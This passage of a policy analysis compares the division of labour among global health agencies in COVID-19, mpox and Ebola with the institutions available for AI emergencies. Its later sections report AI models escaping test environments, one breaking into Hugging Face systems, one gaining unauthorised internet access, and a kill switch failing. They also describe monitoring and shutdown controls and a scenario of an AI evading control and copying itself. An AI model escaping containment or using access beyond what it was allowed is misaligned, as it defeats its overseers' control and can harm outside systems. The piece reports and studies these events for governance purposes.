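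Wellcome argued that a serious review had to consider mergers, and Belgium's delegate wanted reform to be "ambitious and not just cosmetic". But some governments fear losing services. Pakistan warned that a leaner system could weaken WHO's work in countries, and Zimbabwe, speaking for WHO's African Region, wanted more than streamlining at headquarters. Excluding mergers probably made it easier for governments to agree on the process, but it left the most contentious question, whether to merge organizations, to the boards that would lose the most from mergers.

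The Task Force has little time. Its work plan leads to WHO's Executive Board in January 2027 and the World Health Assembly that May, according to *Global Health Architecture* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). The same Assembly is due to consider the PABS annex. Forecasters expect international health aid to fall to less than half its pandemic peak by 2030, so some institutions may have to shrink or close before governments agree who should take over their work.

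## Did the division of labour cause the failures?

Proposals to merge health agencies, or to place a political body above them, usually assume that separating their work did harm. Written out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. States divided the work of pandemic response among separate bodies.
2. The response to COVID-19 failed in known ways.
3. Those failures arose at handoffs, where one body had to take up another's work.
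4. A single body would have avoided them.
5. Governments should therefore join the functions together.

States did divide the work, though less completely than critics sometimes imply. WHO declares emergencies, leads responses, and has a part in surveillance, research priorities and vaccine allocation.

Whether the response failed depends on the standard. COVAX brought vaccines to poorer countries quickly by historical standards, but far too slowly for the people who needed them. Critics of the divided system are right to judge it by what people needed, since a reform is meant to protect them better than before.

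The other two premises, that the failures arose at handoffs and that a single body would have avoided them, are much more doubtful.

### Where the COVID-19 failures arose

The main failures fall into three groups, according to who could have prevented them.

| Where the failure arose | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Inside one body | WHO's Emergency Committee disagreed about declaring an emergency, and the Director-General did not act without its support. The World Bank's pandemic insurance had a 12-week waiting period. CEPI left most access terms out of its first grants. |
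| At a handoff between agencies | Gavi expected the World Bank to pay for much of the work of getting vaccine from airports to clinics, but countries spent more of the Bank's money on doses than Gavi had planned for. No one could move money from ACT-A's vaccine work to its testing work. Humanitarian agencies could not accept the legal risk attached to doses that COVAX had set aside for refugees. |
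| Choices by states | China was slow to disclose evidence of spread between people. Many governments did little in February 2020. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply. India stopped exporting doses. Donors paid their pledges to COVAX late. |

Counting the examples would be of little use, because some did far more damage than others. In the case of the alert, WHO lost eight days before declaring an emergency, but governments then lost weeks by failing to act.

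The result is similar for vaccine supply. Most of COVAX's shortfall in 2021 resulted from India's export halt and rich countries' earlier purchases. COVAX's own allocation choices and poor planning for delivery within countries explain only a small part of it.

Choices by states therefore probably did the most harm. It is harder to say whether mistakes inside single bodies did more harm than failed handoffs between them. The lack of money for tests and health workers was a handoff problem, and no one has a good estimate of how many deaths it caused.

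The sorting also depends on what counts as a handoff. Late payment by donors could count as one, from governments to agencies, and that would make the argument for merging look stronger. But a merged agency would still have to wait for governments to pay.

Some of the lost time does not fit any of the three groups. Governments had never given an international body the job of buying vaccines for the whole world, so when the pandemic began, COVAX's founders had to design a scheme from scratch.

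### What a single body could have changed

A merger would have the advantage of giving one person authority over several agencies' staff and budgets. That person could have moved money from vaccines to tests, if donors had not earmarked it, and could have decided early who would pay for refrigerators and vaccinators.

Many arguments for a single body are arguments for giving it more authority over governments, which a merger alone would not do. The head of a merged agency could not have ordered India to export vaccine or the United States to give up its place in the queue for doses. States would have to grant such powers by treaty, and they have refused to give WHO even much weaker ones.

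Large organizations also have internal handoffs. The 2014 Ebola warnings stalled within WHO, and the single line of authority it created afterwards has since weakened. The head of a single organization can settle a dispute between departments, but only after learning about it.

The best reply from supporters of a merger is that a single institution would have more leverage over countries. WHO gives advice but has little money to reward countries that follow it. An institution that also controlled vaccines and grants could offer them to countries that reported outbreaks quickly. This might work well for countries that depend on outside help, but it would have had much less effect on the rich countries that bought up the vaccine supply, since they did not need the institution's doses or money.

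### What division gained

The divided system had at least three advantages during COVID-19, and a merger would have put some of them at risk.

The independent services ProMED and HealthMap published reports about Wuhan without asking any government's permission. Those reports gave WHO grounds to question China before China notified it. WHO also has scanning software, but because WHO answers to member states, it would find it harder to publish an unconfirmed report that embarrassed one of them.

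CEPI was quick to sign contracts and began its first three COVID-19 vaccine programmes a week before WHO declared an emergency. A research department inside WHO might have waited for the declaration, though it would not have had to if WHO's rules had let it spend money earlier. CEPI's speed therefore came from its freedom to act, and only indirectly from its separate legal status.

**Specialist purchasing.** Gavi and UNICEF already knew how to buy and ship vaccines for poor countries, which helped COVAX make its first deliveries quickly, though neither had worked on this scale before.

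Separate budgets helped again in 2026, when Gavi and the Pandemic Fund committed far more to the Ebola response than WHO's depleted Contingency Fund could. A merged institution might have held all this money in one account, but donors might have given it less.

### Mpox in 2024 and 2025

Mpox is a useful test because an effective vaccine already existed. The US regulator had licensed it against mpox in 2019, so any delay in protecting people in Africa came from money, approvals, politics or delivery. The main dates were as follows:

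| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 August 2024 | Africa CDC declares a continental emergency. |
| 14 August 2024 | WHO declares an international emergency. It releases about $1.45 million from its Contingency Fund. |
| 5 September 2024 | The first doses reach Congo, about 99,000 of them, donated by the European Union. |
| 13 September 2024 | WHO prequalifies the vaccine. |
| 18 September 2024 | Gavi agrees to buy 500,000 doses. |
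| 5 October 2024 | Congo begins vaccinating. |
| 5 September 2025 | WHO ends its emergency. |
| January 2026 | Africa CDC ends its own. |

Having two bodies that could declare an emergency made little difference to when one was declared. Africa CDC declared mpox an emergency one day before WHO, whose Director-General did so on the day its committee met, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*. *Mpox in Africa* (Pkhakadze, 2026) describes the joint Incident Management Support Team through which the two agencies then worked. The Independent Panel's former members had called for this kind of cooperation in August 2024, when they asked WHO, Africa CDC and donors for a "co-ordinated and transparent plan" in a statement carried by allAfrica.

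WHO and Africa CDC did not coordinate the end of their mpox emergency declarations, and Africa CDC kept its own in force about four months longer. The Social Science in Humanitarian Action Platform's *African concerns are global concerns* argues that such decisions raise the question of whose priorities count, because a declaration affects where money goes. Having a separate agency let African officials keep attention on mpox after WHO ended its emergency, but it also meant that donors heard two different judgements about whether there was still an emergency.

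The clearest handoff problem was the vaccine's approval. WHO prequalified the vaccine about five years after the US regulator licensed it. Gavi agreed a purchase five days after prequalification. A body that both approved and bought vaccines might have noticed the missing approval sooner, but it would also have been judging its own purchases.

But countries could send doses without WHO's approval. The European Union's doses arrived in Congo eight days before WHO prequalified the vaccine. Wealthy countries had been using it at home since 2022 and could have donated some earlier, so much of the delay resulted from decisions by states.

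*Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the Independent Panel, in findings published on 30 October 2026, mostly blamed earlier failures. Mpox had circulated for more than 50 years, mainly in poor communities in Central and West Africa, before it spread to 82 countries. By 2023 there were signs that cases in Congo were rising and that a new variant was spreading through sexual contact, but Els Torreele, who wrote the Panel's report, said that "nobody was really listening until August 2024". There is still no rapid diagnostic test for mpox.

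The Panel recommends investing in primary care, community surveillance and research led by affected countries. Helen Clark, its co-chair, called preventable emergencies "a sign of failure", because by the time WHO declares one, it is already too late for many people. The Panel extends the lesson to Ebola and Andes hantavirus, both known diseases. TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) summarizes the Panel's warning that a world unable to manage known diseases will not be ready for an unknown one.

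This diagnosis gives little support to the case for merging agencies. Neglect is a failure to spend money on a problem, and one institution can neglect a disease as easily as several can. The Panel may have been inclined to blame neglect, though, since Torreele and both of its co-chairs had already done so two years earlier in *Mpox* (McNab, Torreele and colleagues, 2024). The Panel also claims that neglect allowed the virus to mutate into more transmissible forms. This is plausible, since more infections give a virus more chances to change, but it is hard to prove.

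Relations between agencies did have some effect. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Mpox*, a case study based on interviews, lists "institutional dynamics" among the factors that affected the speed of the response. But it also lists others, such as competing health priorities, regulatory processes and gaps in the evidence, so we can't conclude that coordination was the main problem just because it was a problem.

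### The Bundibugyo epidemic of 2026

The Ebola epidemic in Congo is a harder test because it began after a decade of reforms, and the agencies tried from early on to work as one. According to *Ebola Outbreak Shows Signs Of Containment In Northeastern DRC* (Fletcher, 2026), the outbreak first surfaced in Ituri province in April. Congo declared it on 15 May, and WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. That two-day gap was a marked improvement on the months of hesitation in 2014 and the eight days in January 2020. The longer delay came before Congo's declaration, while the virus was spreading without an official alert.

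WHO and Africa CDC jointly lead the Incident Management Support Team, and on 5 June they launched a joint plan, which covers June to November and costs $518 million (WHO, 2026). By then the epidemic was already the fourth-largest Ebola outbreak on record. "The outbreak is moving fast and we are still playing catch-up," Tedros said (The Straits Times, *WHO announces $668 million six-month plan to fight Ebola*, 2026; the headline gives the cost in Singapore dollars).

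The table follows the epidemic from that point. The July count is from Langtree (2026), *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates*, and the October count is from Xinhua. The later counts are from WHO, the most recent from its *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths | State of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 381 | 62 | WHO and Africa CDC launch the joint plan. |
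| 30 July | 3,605 | 1,587 | An early vaccine trial is under way in the United Kingdom. |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | The virus has reached 60 health zones (local health districts). |
| 22 October | 9,735 (all countries) | More than 4,690 | Donors have paid 35 percent of their pledges. |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | Two more vaccines are waiting to join the main trial. |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | One of those vaccines has joined it. |

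At the same stage, the West African epidemic had less than a third as many cases. Congo's epidemic has since stopped accelerating, at least in the official counts. Newly confirmed cases fell from about 81 a day between 30 July and 26 August to about 62 a day in the second half of November. But many infections go undetected until it is too late to treat them. Of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to mid-November, 452 occurred outside treatment centres, according to WHO (2026).

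It is unclear how much of the $518 million the joint plan received, because donors also gave money outside it. Even if everything they had released by 25 June had gone to the plan, it would have covered only 23 percent of the cost.

By late October donors had paid about twice the plan's original cost. But the agencies drew up the plan when Congo had 381 confirmed cases, and the case count was now more than 25 times higher. The headline pledges also overstated the cash available for the emergency. Africa CDC described them as a mixture of cash and in-kind help, and the European Union's €500 million included research and longer-term health projects.

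The strongest evidence of a handoff failure in the epidemic is that some of the money donors did release was hard to trace. In October, Africa CDC and Congolese officials raised concerns about $700 million in aid that was unaccounted for and asked aid groups for more information about their finances, according to AsiaOne's *Africa CDC wants aid groups to account better for millions disbursed* (2026). The groups may have spent the money properly without reporting it to the government, but Congo could not direct a response well without knowing who was paying for what.

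**Vaccines.** Researchers had to start with safety trials. The first began in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *First Human Testing Begins for Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccine* (2026), about two months after Congo declared the outbreak. It tested a CEPI-funded Oxford vaccine that uses the same technology as the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. A second trial followed in Uganda, according to Oxford University's *Phase I clinical study of ChAdOx1 BDBV vaccine launches in Uganda* (2026).

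The main trial, Tumaini, offers vaccines to contacts of people with the disease to test whether the vaccines prevent it. The first participant received a dose on 26 October in Bunia, in Ituri, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). The trial started with Ervebo, a vaccine licensed against the related virus that caused the West African epidemic. It added the Oxford vaccine on 30 November and was due to add one from Moderna shortly afterwards.

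CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) shows how many organizations it took to get one vaccine into an efficacy trial. Oxford designed the vaccine and the Serum Institute of India made about 620,000 doses. CEPI paid for its development, independent advisers to WHO recommended it for the trial, and Congo's regulator approved its use there. Congo's national biomedical research institute and the University of Antwerp run the trial.

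If the count began with Congo's declaration, CEPI's 100-day target for a vaccine expired on 23 August, before any vaccine had entered an efficacy trial. Still, in West Africa no one deployed a vaccine for more than a year. Tumaini began less than six months into this outbreak, so the long chain of organizations did not prevent a faster start.

### Conflict, aid cuts and the missing vaccine

WHO considers insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Fighting involving the Rwanda-backed M23 militia has driven people from their homes in the country's east. Tedros has also pointed to barely passable roads, crowded mining areas and attacks on aid workers and clinics by a small minority. Responders aim to follow up 95 percent of the contacts of known patients, but in the eight weeks to early December they reached only 79 to 84 percent. The rate was lowest in North Kivu, one of the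 provinces where the fighting is worst.

Merging agencies in Geneva or Addis Ababa would not end the fighting, but conflict and institutional failure are not entirely separate. In an essay for Geneva Health Files' *Emergency Humanitarian Response ≠ Public Health Epidemic control* (2026), the public health physician Sivakumaran Murgasampillay criticizes responders for treating security and rural access as outside constraints. Murgasampillay argues that these largely determine how the virus spreads, so the response should be built around them, including by negotiating "peace corridors" for health workers. If that is right, the agencies' methods are partly to blame even where armed groups block the roads. But the fault would lie in how all the agencies approach epidemics in war zones, and a single agency could easily make the same mistake.

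Aid cuts are another possible cause. They had shrunk WHO's emergency workforce and outside funding for health in Africa, and weaker surveillance could explain why the virus spread for weeks before Congo declared an outbreak. Remoteness and conflict could also explain the delay, as they had slowed the detection of outbreaks in the region before any cuts.

The lack of a vaccine for the Bundibugyo species of Ebola is partly an institutional failure, since WHO had listed Ebola as a research priority years earlier. But that research produced a vaccine against a different species, and funders gave Bundibugyo little attention because its outbreaks had been small. A merged research agency with the same budget would also have had to choose which rare viruses to work on.

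Comparing the epidemic with two other Ebola outbreaks helps to separate these causes.

| Outbreak | Widespread armed conflict | Effective vaccine at the start | After the 2025 aid cuts | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Congo, 2018–2020 | Yes | Yes | No | 3,317 |
| Uganda, 2026 | No | No | Yes | 20 |
| Congo, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | 12,550 by 2 December |

The international system was divided in all three outbreaks, so its division alone cannot explain why one country had 20 cases and another more than 12,000. When responders had a vaccine, conflict did not lead to an epidemic as large as the one in 2026. Uganda contained the virus without a vaccine, but health workers there could move freely. The combination of conflict and no vaccine looks especially dangerous, though three outbreaks are too few to measure how much each factor contributed.

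### Uganda's rapid control

Uganda faced the same virus at the same time, with the same international agencies and no licensed vaccine. It declared its outbreak over on 28 July, after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, according to Langtree. In August, WHO's Emergency Committee praised the "rapid control" of the disease (*Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

Uganda's foreign minister, Adonia Ayebare, credited strong political leadership, a prepared health system, community trust and cooperation with neighbours, including Congo. A minister has obvious reasons to praise the government, but his list resembles what reviewers found in the countries that did best against COVID-19.

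The comparison is somewhat unfair to Congo. Uganda probably caught its outbreak at a much earlier stage, because its health workers knew from Congo's declaration what to look for. Uganda also had no war in the affected areas. Uganda's success may also have been less complete than it seemed. On 20 October Nigeria confirmed Ebola in a woman who had recently flown in from Uganda. She may have caught the virus elsewhere, or Uganda may have missed some cases.

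Nigeria and Kenya have since had similar success on a smaller scale. By mid-November neither was reporting new cases, and both had begun the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over.

These countries show that a divided international system can be good enough when the national government can coordinate the response itself. But in eastern Congo the state controls only part of the territory, so dozens of outside organizations do work that a health ministry would do elsewhere. Poor coordination among them could matter much more there than in Uganda. A fair test of the argument for merging would therefore concentrate on places where the national government is weak.

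### What evidence would decide the question

The most useful evidence would be a dated record of each step in a response, showing how much time passed between one body finishing its work and the next starting. If the division of labour was the main cause of delay, most of the lost time should fall in those gaps. A few of these gaps can already be measured.

| Handoff | Time taken |
|---|---|
| WHO prequalifies the mpox vaccine; Gavi agrees to buy it | 5 days |
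| WHO declares the Ebola emergency; the Pandemic Fund announces emergency grants | 16 days |
| WHO announces that the Oxford vaccine should join the Ebola trial; the first participant receives it | 26 days |
| Donors pledge money for Ebola at the New York meeting; they pay it | 65 percent of all pledges still unpaid after a month |

The Pandemic Fund's board held a special meeting to approve its grants, according to allAfrica (2026), though countries would have received the money later. In these cases the agencies passed work to one another in days or weeks, while governments took months to pay. This suggests that the slowest handoff is from governments to agencies, and merging the agencies would not remove it. However, the sample is small, and agencies are more likely to publicize handoffs that went well than purchases that stalled or tasks that no one took up.

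Comparing regions would provide a second kind of evidence. The Pan American Health Organization is WHO's regional office for the Americas and also runs its own vaccine purchasing fund, so it combines jobs that separate bodies do in Africa. Researchers could compare the time from a vaccine's approval to the first vaccinations in each region. They would have to allow for the Americas' greater wealth, perhaps by comparing only countries with similar incomes. If the Americas were consistently faster, the case for combining at least those two jobs would be much stronger.

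Tracing the missing $700 million in Congo could also help answer this question. Africa CDC has promised to track each dollar from the donor's commitment to the services it pays for. If the money was held up for months as it passed between organizations, or if several of them paid for the same work in one town while another town got nothing, dividing responsibility did serious damage. The problem was bookkeeping if the organizations spent the money sensibly and only reported it late.

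Finally, WHO and Africa CDC could publish how their joint team made its decisions, especially when the two agencies disagreed, for instance about where to send staff or which province to treat first. Quick compromises would suggest that two bodies can lead together, but if disagreements repeatedly delayed field teams, that would be the best argument yet for putting one agency in charge.

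## Who would do these jobs in an AI emergency

Even the newer pandemic bodies have been through several outbreaks. Most of the institutions that would deal with an AI emergency are only a few years old, and some functions have no institution at all.

### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency moves fast and could do more harm than one company or country can contain. A chatbot that gives customers the wrong refund policy doesn't qualify, because that is an ordinary product fault its operator can correct. Job losses from automation may eventually do much more harm, but they don't qualify either, because they build up over years and leave governments time to debate a response.

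The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by mostly Chinese experts with some foreign contributors, sorts AI risks in a similar way, using two measures. The first is urgency, which covers how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long there is to intervene. The second covers how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. An AI emergency would rank high on both.

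The conference's report sets no numerical threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests one for the worst cases: an AI catastrophe would probably cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The paper describes two ways this could happen. An AI system could help malicious people build weapons of mass destruction, or it could evade its developer's control, acquire resources and copy itself.

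Some events will be hard to classify while they are happening. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself. No one has been hurt at that point, but the danger may not be over. WHO's Emergency Committee faced a similar problem in January 2020, when it had to judge an outbreak from incomplete evidence.

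### Who performs each function today

| Function | Who performs it in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers, government AI institutes, outside evaluators | Mostly voluntary |
| Notification | Developers, who report to national, state or EU authorities | Binding in some places, voluntary elsewhere |
| Declaring an international emergency | No one | Absent |
| Scientific assessment | A UN panel and an international expert report | Voluntary |
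| Financing a response | No dedicated international fund | Absent |
| Stopping a dangerous system | Developers; the EU within its own market | Voluntary for most developers, binding in the EU |
| Leading a response across borders | No one | Absent |
| Monitoring readiness | Non-profit groups and expert panels | Voluntary |

**Detection.** Developers are usually best placed to notice a problem because they have the records of what their models did. In July and August 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which models had left the test environment. The two affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026).

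Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation study what models can do. Their tests may show that a model is dangerous, but they are not designed to detect whether a copy of it is currently misbehaving. Private evaluators also test models, and they can make mistakes. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organization's system after an error by an outside testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article carried by Rep. Lieu's office.

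The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automatically compiles a database of AI incidents from media reports. Like HealthMap, the database can capture only what is already public.

**Notification.** Several jurisdictions now require developers to report serious incidents. Zhang and colleagues describe the main rules, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's own policy.

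| Rules | Main deadlines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five days for serious cybersecurity breaches | The Act is binding. Developers can follow the Code or show that they comply in another way. |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Binding since January 2026 |
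| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours for safety incidents | State law, signed in December 2025 |
| China's AI regulations | Vary by regulation | Reporting is binding; a national guide to emergency response is not |
| OpenAI's disclosure policy | Six business days for cases ready to publish; 12 for those needing a minor investigation | Voluntary |

AI has no equivalent of WHO to receive every report. Developers report to different authorities on different deadlines, and no global rule obliges those authorities to tell other countries. California officials could therefore learn within a day about an incident that starts in their state, while a government elsewhere whose hospitals use the same model remains unaware of it.

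Under its policy, OpenAI informs the public directly, which none of the legal deadlines in the table guarantees. But the company introduced the policy only in September 2026, together with accounts of six earlier incidents. The public learned of the oldest, from October 2025, about 11 months after it happened. A research lead at OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". Days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common reporting protocols.

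**Scientific assessment.** The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026, shortly before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The International AI Safety Report, by a separate group of experts, appeared in February. Both review the evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. They could help governments prepare, but periodic reports are too slow to show whether an incident that began yesterday is spreading, and no AI body has the role of WHO's Emergency Committee.

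**Financing.** The World Internet Conference's assessment of national readiness checks 130 facts about each country, including governance budgets and research funding, but none concerns money for emergency response. A developer would presumably pay to repair its own systems, and a rich government could use its general disaster funds. It is much less clear who would pay to restore hospital computers in a poor country after an AI-enabled cyberattack.

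Mengesha offers an economic explanation for such gaps. A company that slows its work or keeps emergency staff in reserve pays for it, but everyone benefits, including its competitors. Companies also like to keep their plans vague to leave room to bargain with regulators.

**Response.** METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies commonly promise to halt development if a model becomes dangerous before the right safeguards are ready. Mengesha finds that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind name who decides and what evidence they need. But each policy covers only one company's models. In a crisis involving several companies, their leaders might be discussing a joint response for the first time.

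Governments have different powers over AI models. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to order a model withdrawn from its market, according to *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026). This power applies to products, and would probably do little about a model that a company is still training in another country. The United States has relied partly on requests. In June the administration asked OpenAI to release a new model in stages, with approval for each customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). In August, members of Congress were still trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

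Neither companies nor governments could easily recall an open-weight model, because anyone can run it and the developer cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded.

No organization is responsible for leading a response to an AI emergency across companies and borders. In July 2026, the chair of a conference in Shanghai called for international crisis-management mechanisms, which suggests that adequate ones did not yet exist. That month, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Its purposes include promoting safe AI, but it is too new to count as a lead agency.

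**Monitoring.** Private groups do much of the checking. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from other dangerous industries. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, possibly in breach of California law (Forlini, 2026). Such groups can embarrass a company or alert a regulator, but they cannot force the company to change anything.

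### The assessment of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's report contains the broadest recent comparison of national readiness. It covers 13 high-income countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan; eight upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil; and Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

Researchers used public information up to 31 August 2026 to answer the 130 yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether a country had an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the answers under 22 indicators and gave each country a tier for each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The tier depends on meeting specific conditions, not on a points total. The report treats S and A as "relatively stable arrangements" and does not calculate total scores or rank countries.

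| Capacity | Countries in tier S or A | Minimum for tier A |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risk signals | About two-thirds | A responsible body and a risk report, plus regular publication or official warnings |
| Emergency response and review | About 40% | A plan that covers AI; coordination, review or recovery arrangements; an exercise or a real response |
| Cross-border information and exercises | Fewer than 30% | A multinational exercise involving AI, plus a sharing agreement or joint warning |
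| Incident reporting | About a quarter | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of a specific incident |
| Control over deployment | About a fifth | Rules that allow officials to intervene, and an actual case of suspension or restriction |

Many more governments can collect warnings than can act on or share them. In a sample of 24 countries, about 16 have stable arrangements for monitoring, about ten for emergency response, and at most seven for cross-border exercises.

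The conditions for tier A make some of these gaps look larger than they are. A country with strong legal powers to suspend a model cannot reach tier A for deployment control until it has used them, and a good reporting system does not qualify until officials have published a record of an incident. Low figures may therefore partly reflect how few AI incidents governments have handled so far.

In other respects the assessment may be too generous. A single exercise can count as practical experience of emergency response, however badly it went. EU rules also count separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one law can raise the results of three countries. But the assessment relied on public documents, so it could have missed confidential plans, which governments may well have for emergencies involving national security. Like the pandemic readiness scores before COVID-19, these tiers are better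 evidence of missing arrangements than of how well existing ones would work.

### China's emergency planning

China has gone further than most countries in including AI in its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as threats that need monitoring and prevention. At a Politburo study session that April, Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

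A national standards committee, TC260, published a more practical guide in September 2025. It is aimed at companies that provide generative AI services, and divides security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It also adopts the four phases that Chinese law uses for other emergencies:

1. **Prevention and preparedness:** companies invest in plans and safeguards before anything goes wrong.
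2. **Monitoring and early warning:** automated systems check what goes into and comes out of a model in real time.
3. **Response and rescue:** the company acts quickly to contain the incident.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction:** it restores the service and reviews its own performance.

With the existing system, officials do not have to invent a chain of command during a crisis. It has handled natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics since the early 2000s. But it did not prevent the slow disclosure of evidence in Wuhan, so an established plan does not ensure that people report bad news quickly.

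Zhang and colleagues also find that China's current AI rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Providers of many public AI services must register their models and pass a safety assessment before release, but measures against catastrophic risk remain underdeveloped. They recommend that regulators require tests for dangerous capabilities and make leading developers commit to safeguards in advance. These measures would strengthen the first two phases more than the response itself. Zhang and colleagues compare them to making buildings fire-resistant rather than adding fire escapes.

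### OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October 2026

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was a response to something closer to what safety engineers call a near miss. It was not an AI emergency as defined here, because one company was able to contain the problem. The episode shows who performed each function when a real model got past its limits.

OpenAI was already on alert because in July its models had escaped their controls during an evaluation and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After pausing AI training for two weeks in August, the company set a new rule that its monitoring tools would alert safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The teams then had to stop the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused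 AI training for two weeks* (2026).

On 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web gained limited internet access and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报 reported that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that its reviewers received the alert three minutes later. Both steps were well within the new limits.

OpenAI told the public about the incident on 25 September, the fifth working day after it happened. This met the six-day target the company had announced earlier that month. 北京商报's account does not mention any regulator among those alerted. The shortest legal deadlines probably did not apply, since there was no sign of imminent danger to life or damage to critical infrastructure.

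OpenAI also made the decision to halt. It stopped the affected training run first and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and other public products kept running. OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had fixed the weakness and then carry out more security tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives 1 October as the end of the pause.

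A fast alert does not guarantee that a model will be stopped quickly. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that a kill switch failed. In November OpenAI said it now trained its models offline and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That limit does not shorten the time people need to recognize a problem and decide what to do.

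No outside body appears to have had a formal role in stopping the work or approving its restart. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the time the pause ended. There were also reports of a federal inquiry, and companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump. An investigation can later establish whether a company broke the law, but it is a poor substitute for someone who can act during the emergency.

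The circumstances were also favourable, because OpenAI noticed the problem, wanted to stop and controlled the model. It also had strong reasons to be careful after the publicity over Hugging Face. If it had decided to continue, it is unclear which American official could have ordered it to stop.

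## What the pandemic record implies for AI emergencies

Governments could fill some of the gaps in AI emergency response by copying arrangements from global health. The case for copying an arrangement is, first, that it helped during outbreaks or that its absence did harm, and second, that an AI emergency would resemble an outbreak in whatever respect made the arrangement useful. The record of past outbreaks can support only the first claim. The second depends on how AI systems fail, who owns them and who can see what they are doing.

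### How an AI emergency would differ

The closest precedent for the speed of an AI emergency is a cyberattack. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, reports that in May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computer files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. By comparison, COVID-19 had produced 98 known cases outside China a month after Wuhan's first notice. An independent researcher stopped WannaCry's spread on the first evening by buying a web domain, so a first notification on the IHR's timetable for reporting outbreaks could have arrived after the attack was over.

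| | Pandemic | AI emergency | Effect on coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks to cross borders | Possibly minutes | Harder |
| Evidence | Hospitals, laboratories and local officials | The records of a few private companies | Harder for outsiders, though they have fewer parties to ask |
| Stopping the source | No one can recall a virus | The system's owner may be able to shut it down | Easier, unless copies have spread |
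| Secrecy | Governments fear losing trade and travel | They also guard AI capabilities from rivals | Harder |
| Remedy | Vaccines, which are scarce at first | Often a software fix, which anyone can copy | Easier once a fix exists |

The last row needs some qualification. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the attack exploited. Copying the fix cost almost nothing, so rich countries had no reason to hoard it, but many organizations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it. COVAX ran into a similar problem when doses became plentiful but countries struggled to use them. Some AI emergencies would have no software fix. If an AI system helped someone release a pathogen, responders would need a vaccine, and the existing health system would have to supply it.

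Secrecy may be the hardest difference between pandemics and AI to overcome. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the United States sees no reason to constrain its companies by treaty. A fund could compensate a country for trade it loses by reporting an outbreak, but not for revealing a military or commercial advantage to a rival.

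### Five lessons and their conditions

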